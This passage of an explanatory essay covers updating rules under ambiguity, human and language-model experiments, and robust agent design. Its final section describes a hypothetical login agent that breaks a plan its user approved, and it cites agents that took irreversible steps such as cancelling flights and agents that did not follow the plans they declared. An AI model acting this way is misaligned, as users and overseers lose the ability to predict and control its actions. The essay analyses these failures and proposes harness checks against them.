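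The remaining budget depends on the policy, which has an odd effect. Suppose the reference model treats two coins as fair and independent. The policy bets 1 on the second coin landing heads if the first lands heads, and takes a sure 1/2 if the first lands tails. To keep the arithmetic simple, the distance is ordinary relative entropy over the final outcomes, and the budget is 0.0102.

| Moment | Possible chance that the second coin lands heads |
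|---|---|
| Before either toss | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| After the first coin lands heads | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| After the first coin lands tails | exactly 0.50 |

After tails the policy pays a sure amount, so the opponent had no reason to use any of its budget there, and none is left. If someone now offers the agent an unplanned bet on the second coin, the agent trusts its reference model completely, even though the first toss gave it no evidence for doing so. Siniscalchi's complaint about Hanany and Klibanoff's rule therefore applies here too.

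### Carrying forward the payoff that did not arrive

A third design comes from AI alignment research. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of reinforcement learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is intended for agents whose models need not include the true one, according to the entry *infra-Bayesianism* on nLab, an online mathematics wiki. An agent is normally in this situation when the world is more complicated than it is. Each hypothesis describes only some regularities of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about everything else.

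Kosoy and Appel replace the set of priors with a set of pairs (m, b). The first part, m, gives weights to outcomes, like a probability distribution except that the weights need not add up to one. The second part, b, is a payoff that the agent has carried forward from branches that did not occur. An option f, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has the value

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [m(f) + b],

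where m(f) is the weighted sum of the payoffs. An ordinary set of priors is the case in which every m is a probability distribution and every b is 0.

Suppose the agent observes E, and its plan would have paid g outside E. It first works out two numbers:

k = V(0 on E, g elsewhere)

N = V(1 on E, g elsewhere) − k

It then replaces each pair (m, b) with

( m restricted to E, b + m(g outside E) − k ) / N.

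In words, the agent removes the weight on outcomes that the observation has ruled out, adds to b the payoff that this weight would have earned, and rescales everything. With a single prior, k cancels out, N is the probability of E, and the result is Bayes' rule.

In problem 1 the yellow payoff is 0, so k is 0 and N is 7/12. In problem 2 the yellow payoff is 1, so k is 1/4 and N is 3/4. The table shows the updated pairs for three of the priors.

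| Problem | Red balls | Weight on black | Weight on red | Carried payoff b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 4/7 | 5/7 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 40 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 50 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 |

In problem 1, a bet on black is worth 4/7 and a bet on red is worth 3/7, so the agent bets on black. In problem 2, a bet on red is worth 5/9 under every pair, because a rise in the carried payoff exactly offsets any fall in the weight on red. A forward-looking agent loses this hedge. A bet on black is worth only 4/9 in the worst case, so the agent bets on red. It keeps both plans and rejects the Hedge option, whose value of 19/36 is less than both 4/7 and 5/9.

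The plan survives in every other problem as well, provided N is not zero. After E, the value of f is

[V(f on E, g elsewhere) − k] / N,

so the agent ranks its options after E exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans in advance. Machina's rule gives the same ranking. Hanany and Klibanoff's proof that no updating rule for maxmin agents can preserve the whole ranking doesn't apply, because an agent with a different b for each m is no longer a maxmin agent in the original sense.

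The design also keeps what the agent learned about the urn, which is in m, separate from what it gave up, which is in b. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule merges the two. If the agent rescales each m so that its weights add up to one, it gets back every prior that full Bayesian updating would give, from 30 red balls to 50, in both problems. It could answer the engineer's question about bugs from m alone.

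The separation breaks down when the agent weighs several hypotheses against each other. Suppose it gives a weight of 1/2 to the urn's usual set of priors and 1/2 to the hypothesis that there are exactly 40 red balls. Kosoy and Appel's version of Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its N. For the second hypothesis, N is 2/3 in both problems, the plain probability of "not yellow". For the first, N is 7/12 in problem 1, which lowers its weight to 7/15, and 3/4 in problem 2, which raises its weight to 9/17. Whether the announcement counts for or against a hypothesis therefore depends on what yellow would have paid. N measures how much the agent has at stake on the branch under that hypothesis, which equals the probability of the branch only when there is no ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's charge therefore applies again to these weights, and reading them as degrees of belief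 is misleading.

The agent also makes the same choices in the sunk-cost example as Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, because any agent that makes Ellsberg's choices and keeps to its plan must make them.

### What the agent has to remember

The agents in this section all have to remember their plans, unlike an agent with a single prior, which can work out its plan's next step from its current beliefs.

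| Method | What the agent needs after an observation |
|---|---|
| Resolute choice | The plan's instructions for every observation that may still arrive |
| Machina's rule | The original set of priors, its observations so far, and the plan's payoffs on the branches that did not occur |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | The original set of priors, the plan, and the options it had when it made the plan |
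| Hansen and Sargent's rule | The reference model and the worst-case model for the original policy |
| Infra-Bayesian update | The current pairs, and the plan's payoffs on the branches that the next observation may rule out |

Resolute choice requires the simplest record but gives no guidance when something happens that the plan didn't cover. The infra-Bayesian agent can discard its history, because the pairs contain everything from the past that affects its choices. But it still has to work out what the plan would have earned on each branch it is about to leave behind.

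That is a drawback in long tasks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian agent can wait for an observation and then work out its best action for that observation alone. A plan made in advance for ten successive yes-or-no checks has to cover 1,024 possible sequences of results.

The method can fail completely if the agent loses the record. Once the login agent has learned that the provider is up, nothing it can still observe about the cause of the incident depends on whether a backup existed. If it doesn't remember whether one did, it can't tell problem 1 from problem 2 and will make the same repair in both.

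## What have experiments found in people and in language models?

People who make Ellsberg's choices cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, so experimenters can observe which one they give up. In the laboratory, most give up dynamic consistency by departing from their plans. There is much less evidence on language models. One recent study measured single choices under ambiguity and another measured whether agents carry out the plans they write, but neither tested dynamic consistency.

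### The urn example in the laboratory

*A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) tested a version of the urn example on 90 people, nearly all students, in Mannheim in December 2008. The urn held 30 balls, of which 10 were black and the other 20 were red or yellow in a proportion the subjects did not know (the colours are renamed here to match the urn example). Each subject chose between black and red in both problems, then chose again in both, supposing that the drawn ball was not yellow. A winning bet paid 4 euros.

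An indifferent person can switch bets without being inconsistent. The experimenters therefore asked how strongly subjects liked each choice, on a scale from 0 to 5, and dropped six people who answered 0 at least once. Of the other 84 subjects, 46 were ambiguity-averse, 32 were neutral and 6 sought ambiguity. The 46 averse subjects had all planned to bet on black in problem 1 and on red in problem 2.

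| Bets after "not yellow" | Averse subjects | Broken plan |
|---|---|---|
| Black in both problems | 29 | problem 2 |
| Red in both problems | 6 | problem 1 |
| Black in problem 1, red in problem 2 | 6 | neither |
| Red in problem 1, black in problem 2 | 5 | both |

Three in four ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism and broke one plan, and only six kept both plans. Random answers would have put about a quarter of them in each row. The 29 who bet on black twice behaved as full Bayesian updating predicts, and the 6 who bet on red twice behaved as maximum-likelihood updating predicts. Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler had also found support for full Bayesian updating in an earlier experiment, but they used hypothetical payoffs and assumed consequentialism instead of testing it.

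The 29 may still have discarded some priors. A subject who thought that any number of red balls from 0 to 20 was possible would also choose black under Cheng's intermediate rule whenever the rule's weight is below 1/4. The result therefore suggests that most people discard few priors, if any.

All 32 neutral subjects bet as an expected-utility maximiser might in the first two questions, but 11 of them broke a plan after the supposed announcement. A test that uses only single choices would have classed these 11 as ordinary Bayesians.

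The main weakness of the design is that subjects only imagined hearing an announcement before choosing. They also answered all four questions on the same sheet.

### A hedge that disappears

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam a real announcement. They first measured each person's attitude to ambiguity with a three-colour bag. A second bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown proportion that was the same for both halves. Subjects named a winning colour for odd cards and another for even, and a win paid 10 euros.

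Naming blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins on exactly 67 cards, whatever the mix. It is therefore a perfect hedge, and slightly better than naming red twice, which wins on 66. A participant then drew a card and revealed whether its number was odd or even, and the subjects chose a colour again. If the number was odd, the bet on yellow no longer counted, and blue could win on anywhere from 1 to 67 of the 100 odd cards.

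Every possible mix gives "odd" a probability of 1/2, so a maximum-likelihood agent discards no priors and switches to red, as a full Bayesian agent does. The experiment can therefore show whether people keep their plans, but not which of the two updating rules they use.

Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 22 chose the hedge. After the announcement, 17 of the 22 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Overall, 47 per cent of the 51 subjects violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism.

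The first of these figures is probably too low. Across the whole sample, 43 people named red for both halves, although the hedge was better by one card. Most of them were averse or hard to classify. If they name red again after the announcement, their choice counts as consistent, even though they never had a hedge to lose. When Bleichrodt and colleagues stop counting these choices as consistent, only 17.6 per cent of averse subjects keep their plans. They quote 14.5 per cent from the 2012 published version of the Mannheim experiment.

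They suggest that some people missed the hedge or disliked its complexity. Dominiak and Schnedler found in 2011 that people rated a coin toss between two complementary ambiguous bets below either bet on its own. A maxmin agent is uncertainty averse, so it would rate the toss at least as highly as the bets. People can therefore avoid unknown odds without valuing hedges as the theory requires. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that maxmin expected utility has had little support in experiments generally.

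Their subjects also didn't know, when they first chose, that they would choose again. Even a sophisticated person couldn't plan around the second choice, so the high rate of reversal is not evidence of naivety. The stakes were also small, since choosing red over the hedge cost 5 cents on average.

### Do people foresee their reversals?

Georgalos (2021) studied whether people violate one of the two principles as part of a conscious strategy. The analysis rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. Among those who were not neutral to ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute. An earlier version, Georgalos (2016), had subjects choose portfolios.

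In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023), people divided a sum of money twice, with an ambiguous event after each decision. The researchers classified participants as resolute, sophisticated, expected-utility or myopic (naive). A substantial share belonged to the first three types and so showed no dynamic inconsistency.

Half of this experiment used real money and half used hypothetical sums. Myopic behaviour was slightly more common when the sums were hypothetical, and in most of those cases people treated ambiguity much like ordinary risk. Hypothetical payoffs may also affect the results of tests on language models, where the payoffs are nearly always just numbers in a prompt.

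These findings are compatible with the urn results. A sophisticated person who is told "not yellow" still prefers to switch, so such a person would have given the same answers as a naive one in the Mannheim experiment.

### Information of unknown reliability

If most ambiguity-averse people are sophisticated, some of them should turn down free information. Dilation is the clearest theoretical reason to do so. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested a case close to the two-coin example. Subjects bet on an urn with known odds and then received a message about the result. A draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true, so its reliability was ambiguous.

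Under the usual updating models, the set of priors widens after such a message, so an ambiguity-averse person should value the bet less. The ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuations, while the ambiguity-seeking subjects raised theirs substantially, as the models predict. Subjects also changed their valuations of bets on ambiguous urns a good deal after ambiguous messages, so they were not ignoring all such information. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the work in 2023.

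This seems to conflict with the Rotterdam result, where the announcement also had the same probability under every prior but averse people did abandon their bets. One possible explanation for both results is that people look for an option whose odds are plainly known. The urn bet in the first experiment still looked like such an option after an unreliable message, and the red cards in the second looked like one after the announcement. Neither experiment was designed to test this explanation. If it is right, dilation gives people less reason to refuse information than the theory implies, but an announcement that destroys a hedge could still give them a reason to refuse it.

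The price people put on information would show this more directly. *The price for instrumentally valuable information* (Bricet, 2018) proposed measuring that price by letting subjects watch draws from an urn, with replacement, before they bet. Those draws are evidence about the urn's contents, while the announcement in the urn example is about one ball that the agent has already bet on. A person might therefore value the draws and still pay to avoid the announcement.

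### Single choices by language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered language models a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt left the other's mix unspecified. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a sum that the researchers varied, such as 30 dollars. They tested Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1, and Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), and compared models that reason in writing before answering with models that answer at once.

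Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the options.

The same models could behave quite differently when the odds were known. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose a gamble over a sure sum almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. Models that reasoned also did better on tests of the axioms of expected utility, including independence, although these tests all used known probabilities. The urn example assumes an agent that treats money linearly and avoids unknown odds.

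However, the ambiguity task doesn't establish that the models have Ellsberg preferences, because the winning colour was always red. A model that believed the unknown urn contained fewer red balls would choose the known urn every time, even if it weren't averse to ambiguity. Ellsberg could exclude this explanation because people preferred the known urn for both colours.

Ties are another problem. An agent that thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns, and loses nothing by always picking the known one. The prompt had no option for indifference, and the researchers had each model output its most probable next word at every step, so a very slight lean towards the known urn can make a model choose it nearly 100 per cent of the time. Bleichrodt and colleagues dealt with this problem in people by adding the extra card, so that participants who avoided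 ambiguity gave something up.

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' emotional state, because sadness reduces ambiguity aversion in people. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad made it slightly more averse to ambiguity, the opposite of the effect in people. Adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activations made it less averse, especially at high stakes, and had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

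These results suggest that a model's attitude to ambiguity can shift for reasons unrelated to the odds. If that attitude shifts between planning and acting, the model may reverse its choice even when its updating rule and set of priors are not the cause. A direct test of dynamic inconsistency has to account for this possibility.

### Declared plans and executed plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had a model write a plan for a task, then gave the plan as text to a standard agent loop called *ReAct*. The model was free to depart from the plan. A rule-based checker counted a run as faithful if every step it could check appeared among the actions in the planned order, with any number of other actions in between.

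They used four benchmarks: ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), and Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites). The table shows the percentage of faithful runs.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

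The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 per cent. Longer plans survived less often. On ALFWorld, 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps survived, compared with 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven steps and almost none of the longer ones.

These percentages are rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the checker's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, so even people often find it unclear whether a run followed its plan.

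Oota and colleagues then replaced the standard loop with executors that build the plan into the control flow. The success rates below are for DeepSeek-V4.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Plan supplied as text | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| One step at a time, plan revised when necessary | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
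| Subgoals delegated to workers | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Several plans tried, best result kept | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The paper's headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 on household tasks (ALFWorld) and from 0.36 to 0.44 on software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), compare a plan supplied as text with the best executor for each benchmark. The executor that scored 0.92 gets several attempts at each task. The executor closest to resolute choice simply makes the agent follow a fixed plan. It gained 0.08 on ALFWorld and 0.01 on SWE-bench Verified but lost 0.10 on WebArena. The large gains therefore seem to come more from how the executors divide up the work and from repeated attempts than from keeping to a plan.

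The study does not identify why agents drop their plans. An agent may run out of steps, click the wrong thing, lose track, or sensibly skip a step it finds unnecessary. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) examined 104 tasks on live websites and found that carrying out individual clicks and entries was the main bottleneck. Plans in ordinary language had 5.5 subgoals on average, compared with 3.0 in plans based on expert annotations, and 29 per cent of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. Replanning once after a subgoal failed improved the success rate substantially.

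Most plans in these studies are also lists of steps that don't specify what the agent would choose after each observation it expects. An agent that abandons its list because a page loads unexpectedly is not reversing a preference, because it had no earlier preference about that page.

### A direct test on a language model

A test of dynamic inconsistency needs an observation that the agent foresees, a strict preference before it and a choice after it. The urn example has all three, but after "not yellow" a full Bayesian agent prefers black by only 1/63, which random variation in a model's answers could hide. If the urn can hold anywhere from 10 to 70 red balls, instead of 30 to 50, the margin before the observation is 1/4 in both problems, and afterwards the agent prefers black by 0.36 to 0.20.

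The model would face problem 1 and problem 2 in separate conversations, under three conditions:

- *No information.* The model bets on black or red, and nobody announces anything.
- *Commitment.* The model knows that an announcement is coming and names its bet for "not yellow". The software places that bet without asking again.
- *Free choice.* The model knows that an announcement is coming and that it will bet afterwards. A tool then returns "not yellow", and the model bets.

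Each cell of the next table gives the predicted bet in problem 1, followed by the one in problem 2.

| Agent | No information | Commitment | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | black, red | black, red | black, black |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | black, red | black, red | red, red |
| Keeps its plan | black, red | black, red | black, red |
| Plans with the rectangular hull | black, red | black, black | black, black |
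| Single prior, fewer than 40 red balls expected | black, black | black, black | black, black |
| Single prior, more than 40 red balls expected | red, red | red, red | red, red |

Different choices under commitment and free choice are evidence of dynamic inconsistency. An agent that uses the rectangular hull gives up the red bet in problem 2 merely because the announcement is coming, and the condition without information is included to identify such agents.

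The tester could separate naive agents from sophisticated ones by offering, before the free-choice condition, to cancel the announcement for a fee of 0.10. A sophisticated full Bayesian agent pays in problem 2, where it expects the announcement to lower its guaranteed value from 0.67 to 0.42. A sophisticated maximum-likelihood agent pays in problem 1, and a sophisticated agent that uses the hull pays in both. Naive agents and agents that keep their plans do not pay in either problem.

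The tester can also measure how many priors a model discards. After the model learns "not yellow", the tester offers it a choice between a bet on red and a sure amount, and varies the amount until the model is indifferent. That amount is 0.20 under full Bayesian updating, 0.64 under maximum-likelihood updating, and 0.50 under Cheng's rule with a weight of 1/2. The measure makes sense only for a model whose later bets do not depend on what yellow would have paid.

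The studies above suggest several precautions for testing a model. The tester should swap the colours and the order of the options, and sample many answers instead of taking only the most probable one. Raising the prize on the rejected colour by a few per cent would show whether the model's preference is strict. Bleichrodt and colleagues let subjects start the card task only after they correctly answered questions about the rules, and a model should pass a similar check. The instructions should list everything the tool can return, to rule out Hill's explanation that the agent expected other news.

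Ellsberg's urns are probably in language models' training data, so it would be wise to repeat the test as the login incident, with the backup provider in place of the payoff on yellow. The tester should also run the free-choice condition both with and without asking the model to write a plan first. A model that has its plan in context may copy it, and its bet would then be weak evidence of what it prefers after the announcement.

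## What follows for an agent that replans after every tool call?

An agent that replans after every tool call makes a fresh choice at each point of a decision tree, which is the setting of the theorems on dynamic consistency. Experiments on language models have not yet tested for the reversal in the urn example, so the argument that working agents are exposed to it rests on how developers build them.

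### How the loop matches the theory

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) divides an agent's work into planning rounds. In each round, the model receives the task description and its past observations, then returns a list of actions. The agent carries these out until the next round begins. An agent that replans after every tool call carries out one action per round.

If the agent chooses in each round only by which continuation is best from its current state, it is consequentialist in the decision theorists' sense. FLARE, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), works this way. It simulates possible futures from the current state, uses their outcomes to evaluate the present options, takes one action and searches again from the new state. A branch that did not occur is not in the search tree, so its payoffs can't affect the choice.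 In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter model with FLARE often beat GPT-4o reasoning step by step. The environments were deterministic and the agent knew their rules, so there was no ambiguity and replanning could not undo a hedge.

Most agents are harder to classify. A language model usually reads its whole transcript, which may mention a backup login provider, and it could take the backup into account even after learning that the main provider is up. But a prompt such as "given the current state, choose the best next step" steers it to look only forward.

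The theory also requires a set of priors, which an agent can get in several ways. Its developers may run an ensemble of models and score each action by the lowest estimate any of them gives. The model may write out several hypotheses about the environment and look for an action that does acceptably well under all of them. Or the prompt may instruct the model to assume the worst. That instruction doesn't specify the set, and the model may interpret it differently at each step. The agent could then change its action because its set of priors changed, rather than because it lost a hedge. A better prompt might prevent the first kind of change but would not prevent the second.

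The case of an agent that writes down its hypotheses shows most clearly how ordinary engineering choices become updating rules. Suppose the login agent has written down three hypotheses, that software bugs caused 30, 40 or 50 of the 120 past incidents. The provider check returns "up", which had probability 7/12, 2/3 and 3/4 under these hypotheses, respectively.

- If the harness keeps every hypothesis that the result has not ruled out, all three survive. This resembles full Bayesian updating. The agent restores the configuration file and breaks its plan for problem 2, in which the backup provider exists.
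- If the harness drops any hypothesis that gave the result less than four-fifths of the highest probability, the hypothesis of 30 bugs goes. This is a softened form of maximum-likelihood updating. Patching the bug now works with probability at least 1/2 and restoring the file with probability at least 4/9, so the agent patches, and breaks its plan for problem 1.

A developer who prunes unlikely hypotheses merely to save tokens has thus also chosen which plan the agent will break.

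*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* separates *conservative* planning, in which the model relies only on facts it has verified, from *aggressive* planning, in which it writes out a complete route to the goal. Conservative planning differs from worst-case planning because a planner can decline to assume a fact without scoring options by their worst case. A conservative planner that has made no plan for a tool result cannot contradict itself when the result arrives. But if it then chooses by the worst case, it restores the file, and its guaranteed value in problem 2 is still 7/12 instead of 2/3.

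### Twenty-four incidents

A single reversal in the urn example loses the agent only 1/12 of a point, but an agent that handles many tasks can repeat the loss. Suppose the agent faces 24 copies of problem 2, each with its own urn, and uses full Bayesian updating. The table shows expected totals when every urn has the same number of red balls.

| Red balls in each urn | Times the agent hears "not yellow" | Points if it keeps its plan (red) | Points if it replans (black) |
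|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 18 | 16 | 14 |

Keeping the plan guarantees 16 points and replanning guarantees 14. Replanning does better if red balls are scarcer than black ones, so an agent that replans may well log a higher score, even though it could guarantee less beforehand. No other way of betting can guarantee more than 16, even one that learns from earlier draws, because if there are 40 red balls, every bet has the same chance of winning.

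Success rates would be a poor way to detect the problem. In the worst case for replanning, the two-point gap over 24 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and it would take about 430 tasks for the expected gap to reach twice its standard deviation. Departures are much easier to detect, because the agent abandons its plan in 14 to 18 of the 24 tasks.

The result changes if all 24 tasks use the same urn, whose mix is unknown. A naive agent still bets on black every time, because it expects to bet on red later and a red bet is worth 2/3 whatever the mix. A sophisticated agent that doesn't randomise knows it will bet on black in the last task. That bet does badly if there are many red balls, so the agent hedges by betting on red in the task before. Working backwards, it bets on red in the first 23 tasks and on black only in the last, which guarantees 15.9 points. A long task can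 therefore reduce the problem, but only for an agent that foresees its own choices and knows that the same unknown mix affects every task.

### Training for the worst case

Developers can also train a model to optimise for the worst case. In one approach, an adversary picks an environment, the agent runs to the end of its task, and the reward covers the whole trajectory. Another approach takes the worst case inside each *backup*, the step in which a learning algorithm updates a state's value from the values of its possible successors, as the robust Bellman equation does.

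In the urn example, the two approaches produce different agents. The table shows how the best policy for problem 2 performs under the original priors, assuming that training finds that policy.

| Where the worst case enters | Learned bet after "not yellow" | Guaranteed points in 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | red | 16 |
| Each step, with nature choosing before it sees the bet | a coin toss between the colours | 15 |
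| Each step, with nature choosing after it sees the bet | black | 14 |

An agent trained on whole trajectories keeps to its plan when the announcement arrives because training has already fixed its response to each history, so it makes no new calculation. The best such policy is by definition the best advance plan, though real training only approximates that policy.

Inconsistency returns if any part of the system re-optimises midway through a task. This could happen if a developer adds a FLARE-style search at run time and scores its simulated futures by the worst case, or saves training time by starting some episodes from mid-task states. Worst-case training on episodes that begin just after "not yellow" teaches a coin toss, because the yellow payoff never appears in them. Both examples are arguments from the theory, and follow the same pattern as the trader who re-solved the problem on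 arriving in town.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with known risks, where the objective is *conditional value-at-risk*, roughly the average of an agent's worst outcomes. When this objective applies to the return of a whole trajectory, no step-by-step equation over the ordinary states can represent it, and the usual solution adds a continuous variable to the state. An agent that pursues a trajectory-level goal one step at a time has to keep some record beyond the ordinary state.

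Step-level training needs no such record and gives a consistent policy, but it assumes the environment can change at every step. Grand-Clément shows that learning then has no value. In the earlier problem with two possible kernels, that assumption halved a patient agent's guaranteed return. It is hard to avoid. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even where a particular kind of reward lets a non-rectangular set work with step-by-step calculation, some rectangular set gives the same values and policies. Inventory planning has the same divide. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) compares a *static* formulation, with one worst case for the whole horizon, with a *dynamic* one, which has a worst case at each stage. The two are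 equivalent for rectangular sets.

### What recent work on robust agents trains for

Recent work on tool-using agents rarely uses step-level worst cases. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a trajectory-level worst case. It trains an attacker model and a defender agent together. The attacker writes a user's request, the tool definitions and the observations the tools will return, some of which contain malicious content. The defender then attempts the task several times, and a judge model scores each complete trajectory +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is minus the defender's average score. Because the attacker sets up the environment before the run, it resembles a nature that chooses once.

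This is only roughly a worst-case objective. If the defender fails every attempt in the same way, its scores don't differ and the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the scores vary, and also mix in harmless tasks. In their tests, the defender resisted attacks better and kept its general abilities, but they did not test whether it keeps to a plan.

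Other methods train the agent on random problems and optimise its average performance. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, make simulated users ambiguous or inconsistent and make tools fail, truncate their output or return misleading results. Noise affects at most half of the attempts at each task, and the training makes the noise harder once the gap in success between clean and noisy attempts falls below 0.05. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.4 per cent on a noisy version of a retail customer-service benchmark, compared with 31.8 per cent after the same training without noise. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also trains tool-using agents with *domain randomisation*, which varies the training conditions at random.

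An agent that averages over random environments chooses under one probability distribution over those environments. If it does this perfectly, it is dynamically consistent by the law of iterated expectations. Its protection against an unusual environment is limited by the mix of noise the developers chose.

The only example I found of taking a worst case inside the backup comes from ordinary language-model training. *DVPO* (2025) compares its method with a baseline, *robust Bellman PPO*, that takes a minimum within each value update, and reports that the baseline explored too little.

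Two more papers use "robust" in senses that have little to do with plans. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) seeks to improve a model's performance on the data source where it does worst. With one adaptive sampler, a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its worst source rose from 14.7 to 16.0 per cent, while its average accuracy hardly changed. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) seeks to keep an agent's performance stable when its own policy is perturbed, in an environment with fixed transition probabilities.

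### Lost plans and lost payoffs

To stick to its plan, an agent has to remember either the plan or the payoffs on the branches that did not occur. It may lose both during a long task. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues point out that a harness can carry a long task through a short context by summarising or discarding the state between steps, at some risk to correctness. Developers call replacing older text with a summary *context compaction*.

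A summary that is good by ordinary standards is likely to leave out a fact this agent needs. Once the provider check returns "up", the backup provider no longer affects the repair, so the summary would omit it, even though it is the only fact that distinguishes problem 2 from problem 1.

Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, raise a similar worry about facts that later decisions depend on, since a summary may discard the events and sources behind them. Their system keeps every record with its source and selects a temporary set of records for each decision. They tested it on planning, web research and software repair.

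| Method, with GPT-5.6-luna | Average success over three benchmarks (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ReAct, the standard loop | 44.5 |
| ACON, which compresses the history | 22.7 |
| Adaptive Consistency Graph | 50.2 |

The compressed agent did much worse than the standard loop, but the authors caution that their analysis does not show that inconsistent state caused the failure. Their system's advantage is also uneven. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the standard loop beat it on web research by 68.2 to 62.7 per cent.

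Even this system might lose a hedge. It stores the user's requirements word for word, so it would keep a backup provider mentioned in the instructions. A record of a backup revealed by an earlier tool call would also stay in memory, but the system selects records partly by their similarity to the task and the latest event. If the latest event is "The provider is up," it may not retrieve a note about what happens when the provider is down.

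Handing part of a task to a *subagent*, a separate model instance with its own context, has the same effect by design. A parent agent that writes "the provider is up; find the best repair" presents one branch of the decision tree as a complete problem. The subagent will choose as a consequentialist even if the parent would not.

The simplest fix is for the parent to send the planned action, "the provider is up; patch the bug", along with the request, but this doesn't help when the subagent meets something the plan didn't cover. A fuller fix is to send the payoff carried forward, as in the infra-Bayesian update. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small working agent with this update. It shows that the record need not grow with each observation, because the update maps straight lines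 to straight lines and creates no new corners in the set. In problem 2, the parent would have to send only six numbers: the weight on black, the weight on red and the carried payoff for each of the two extreme priors. The subagent can work out from these that red is the better bet, without learning what the yellow ball would have paid. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent only on problems without changing states and leave multi-step tasks to future work, so nobody has measured whether this works in a handover.

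### The user who approved the plan

Suppose the login agent tells a user that it plans to check the provider and patch the bug if the provider is up. The user approves. The check returns "up", but the agent restores the configuration file instead.

Users often accept a change of plan when an agent finds something unexpected, but here the plan had already provided for what the agent found. The agent could explain that the file has the better worst-case chance of working, 44 per cent against 43 per cent for the other repair, but it could have worked out those figures before asking for approval. The user approved a plan with a guaranteed value of 2/3 and got one with a guaranteed value of 7/12. Approval is meant to let the user predict what the agent will do, and it failed to do that for this result, whether or not the agent's reversal was irrational.

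A harness could catch such a case by comparing each action with the approved plan. If the plan covers the tool result, the harness lets the agent proceed when the action matches, and stops it and asks when the action differs. If the plan doesn't cover the result, the agent may replan or ask, depending on the stakes.

An agent that reviews its plan only after a tool call will be too late to prevent a mistake that can't be undone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, and decline the other or ask for clarification. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents took an irreversible step before noticing the reason not to, such as cancelling a flight before finding that the instructions for rebooking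 it contradicted each other.

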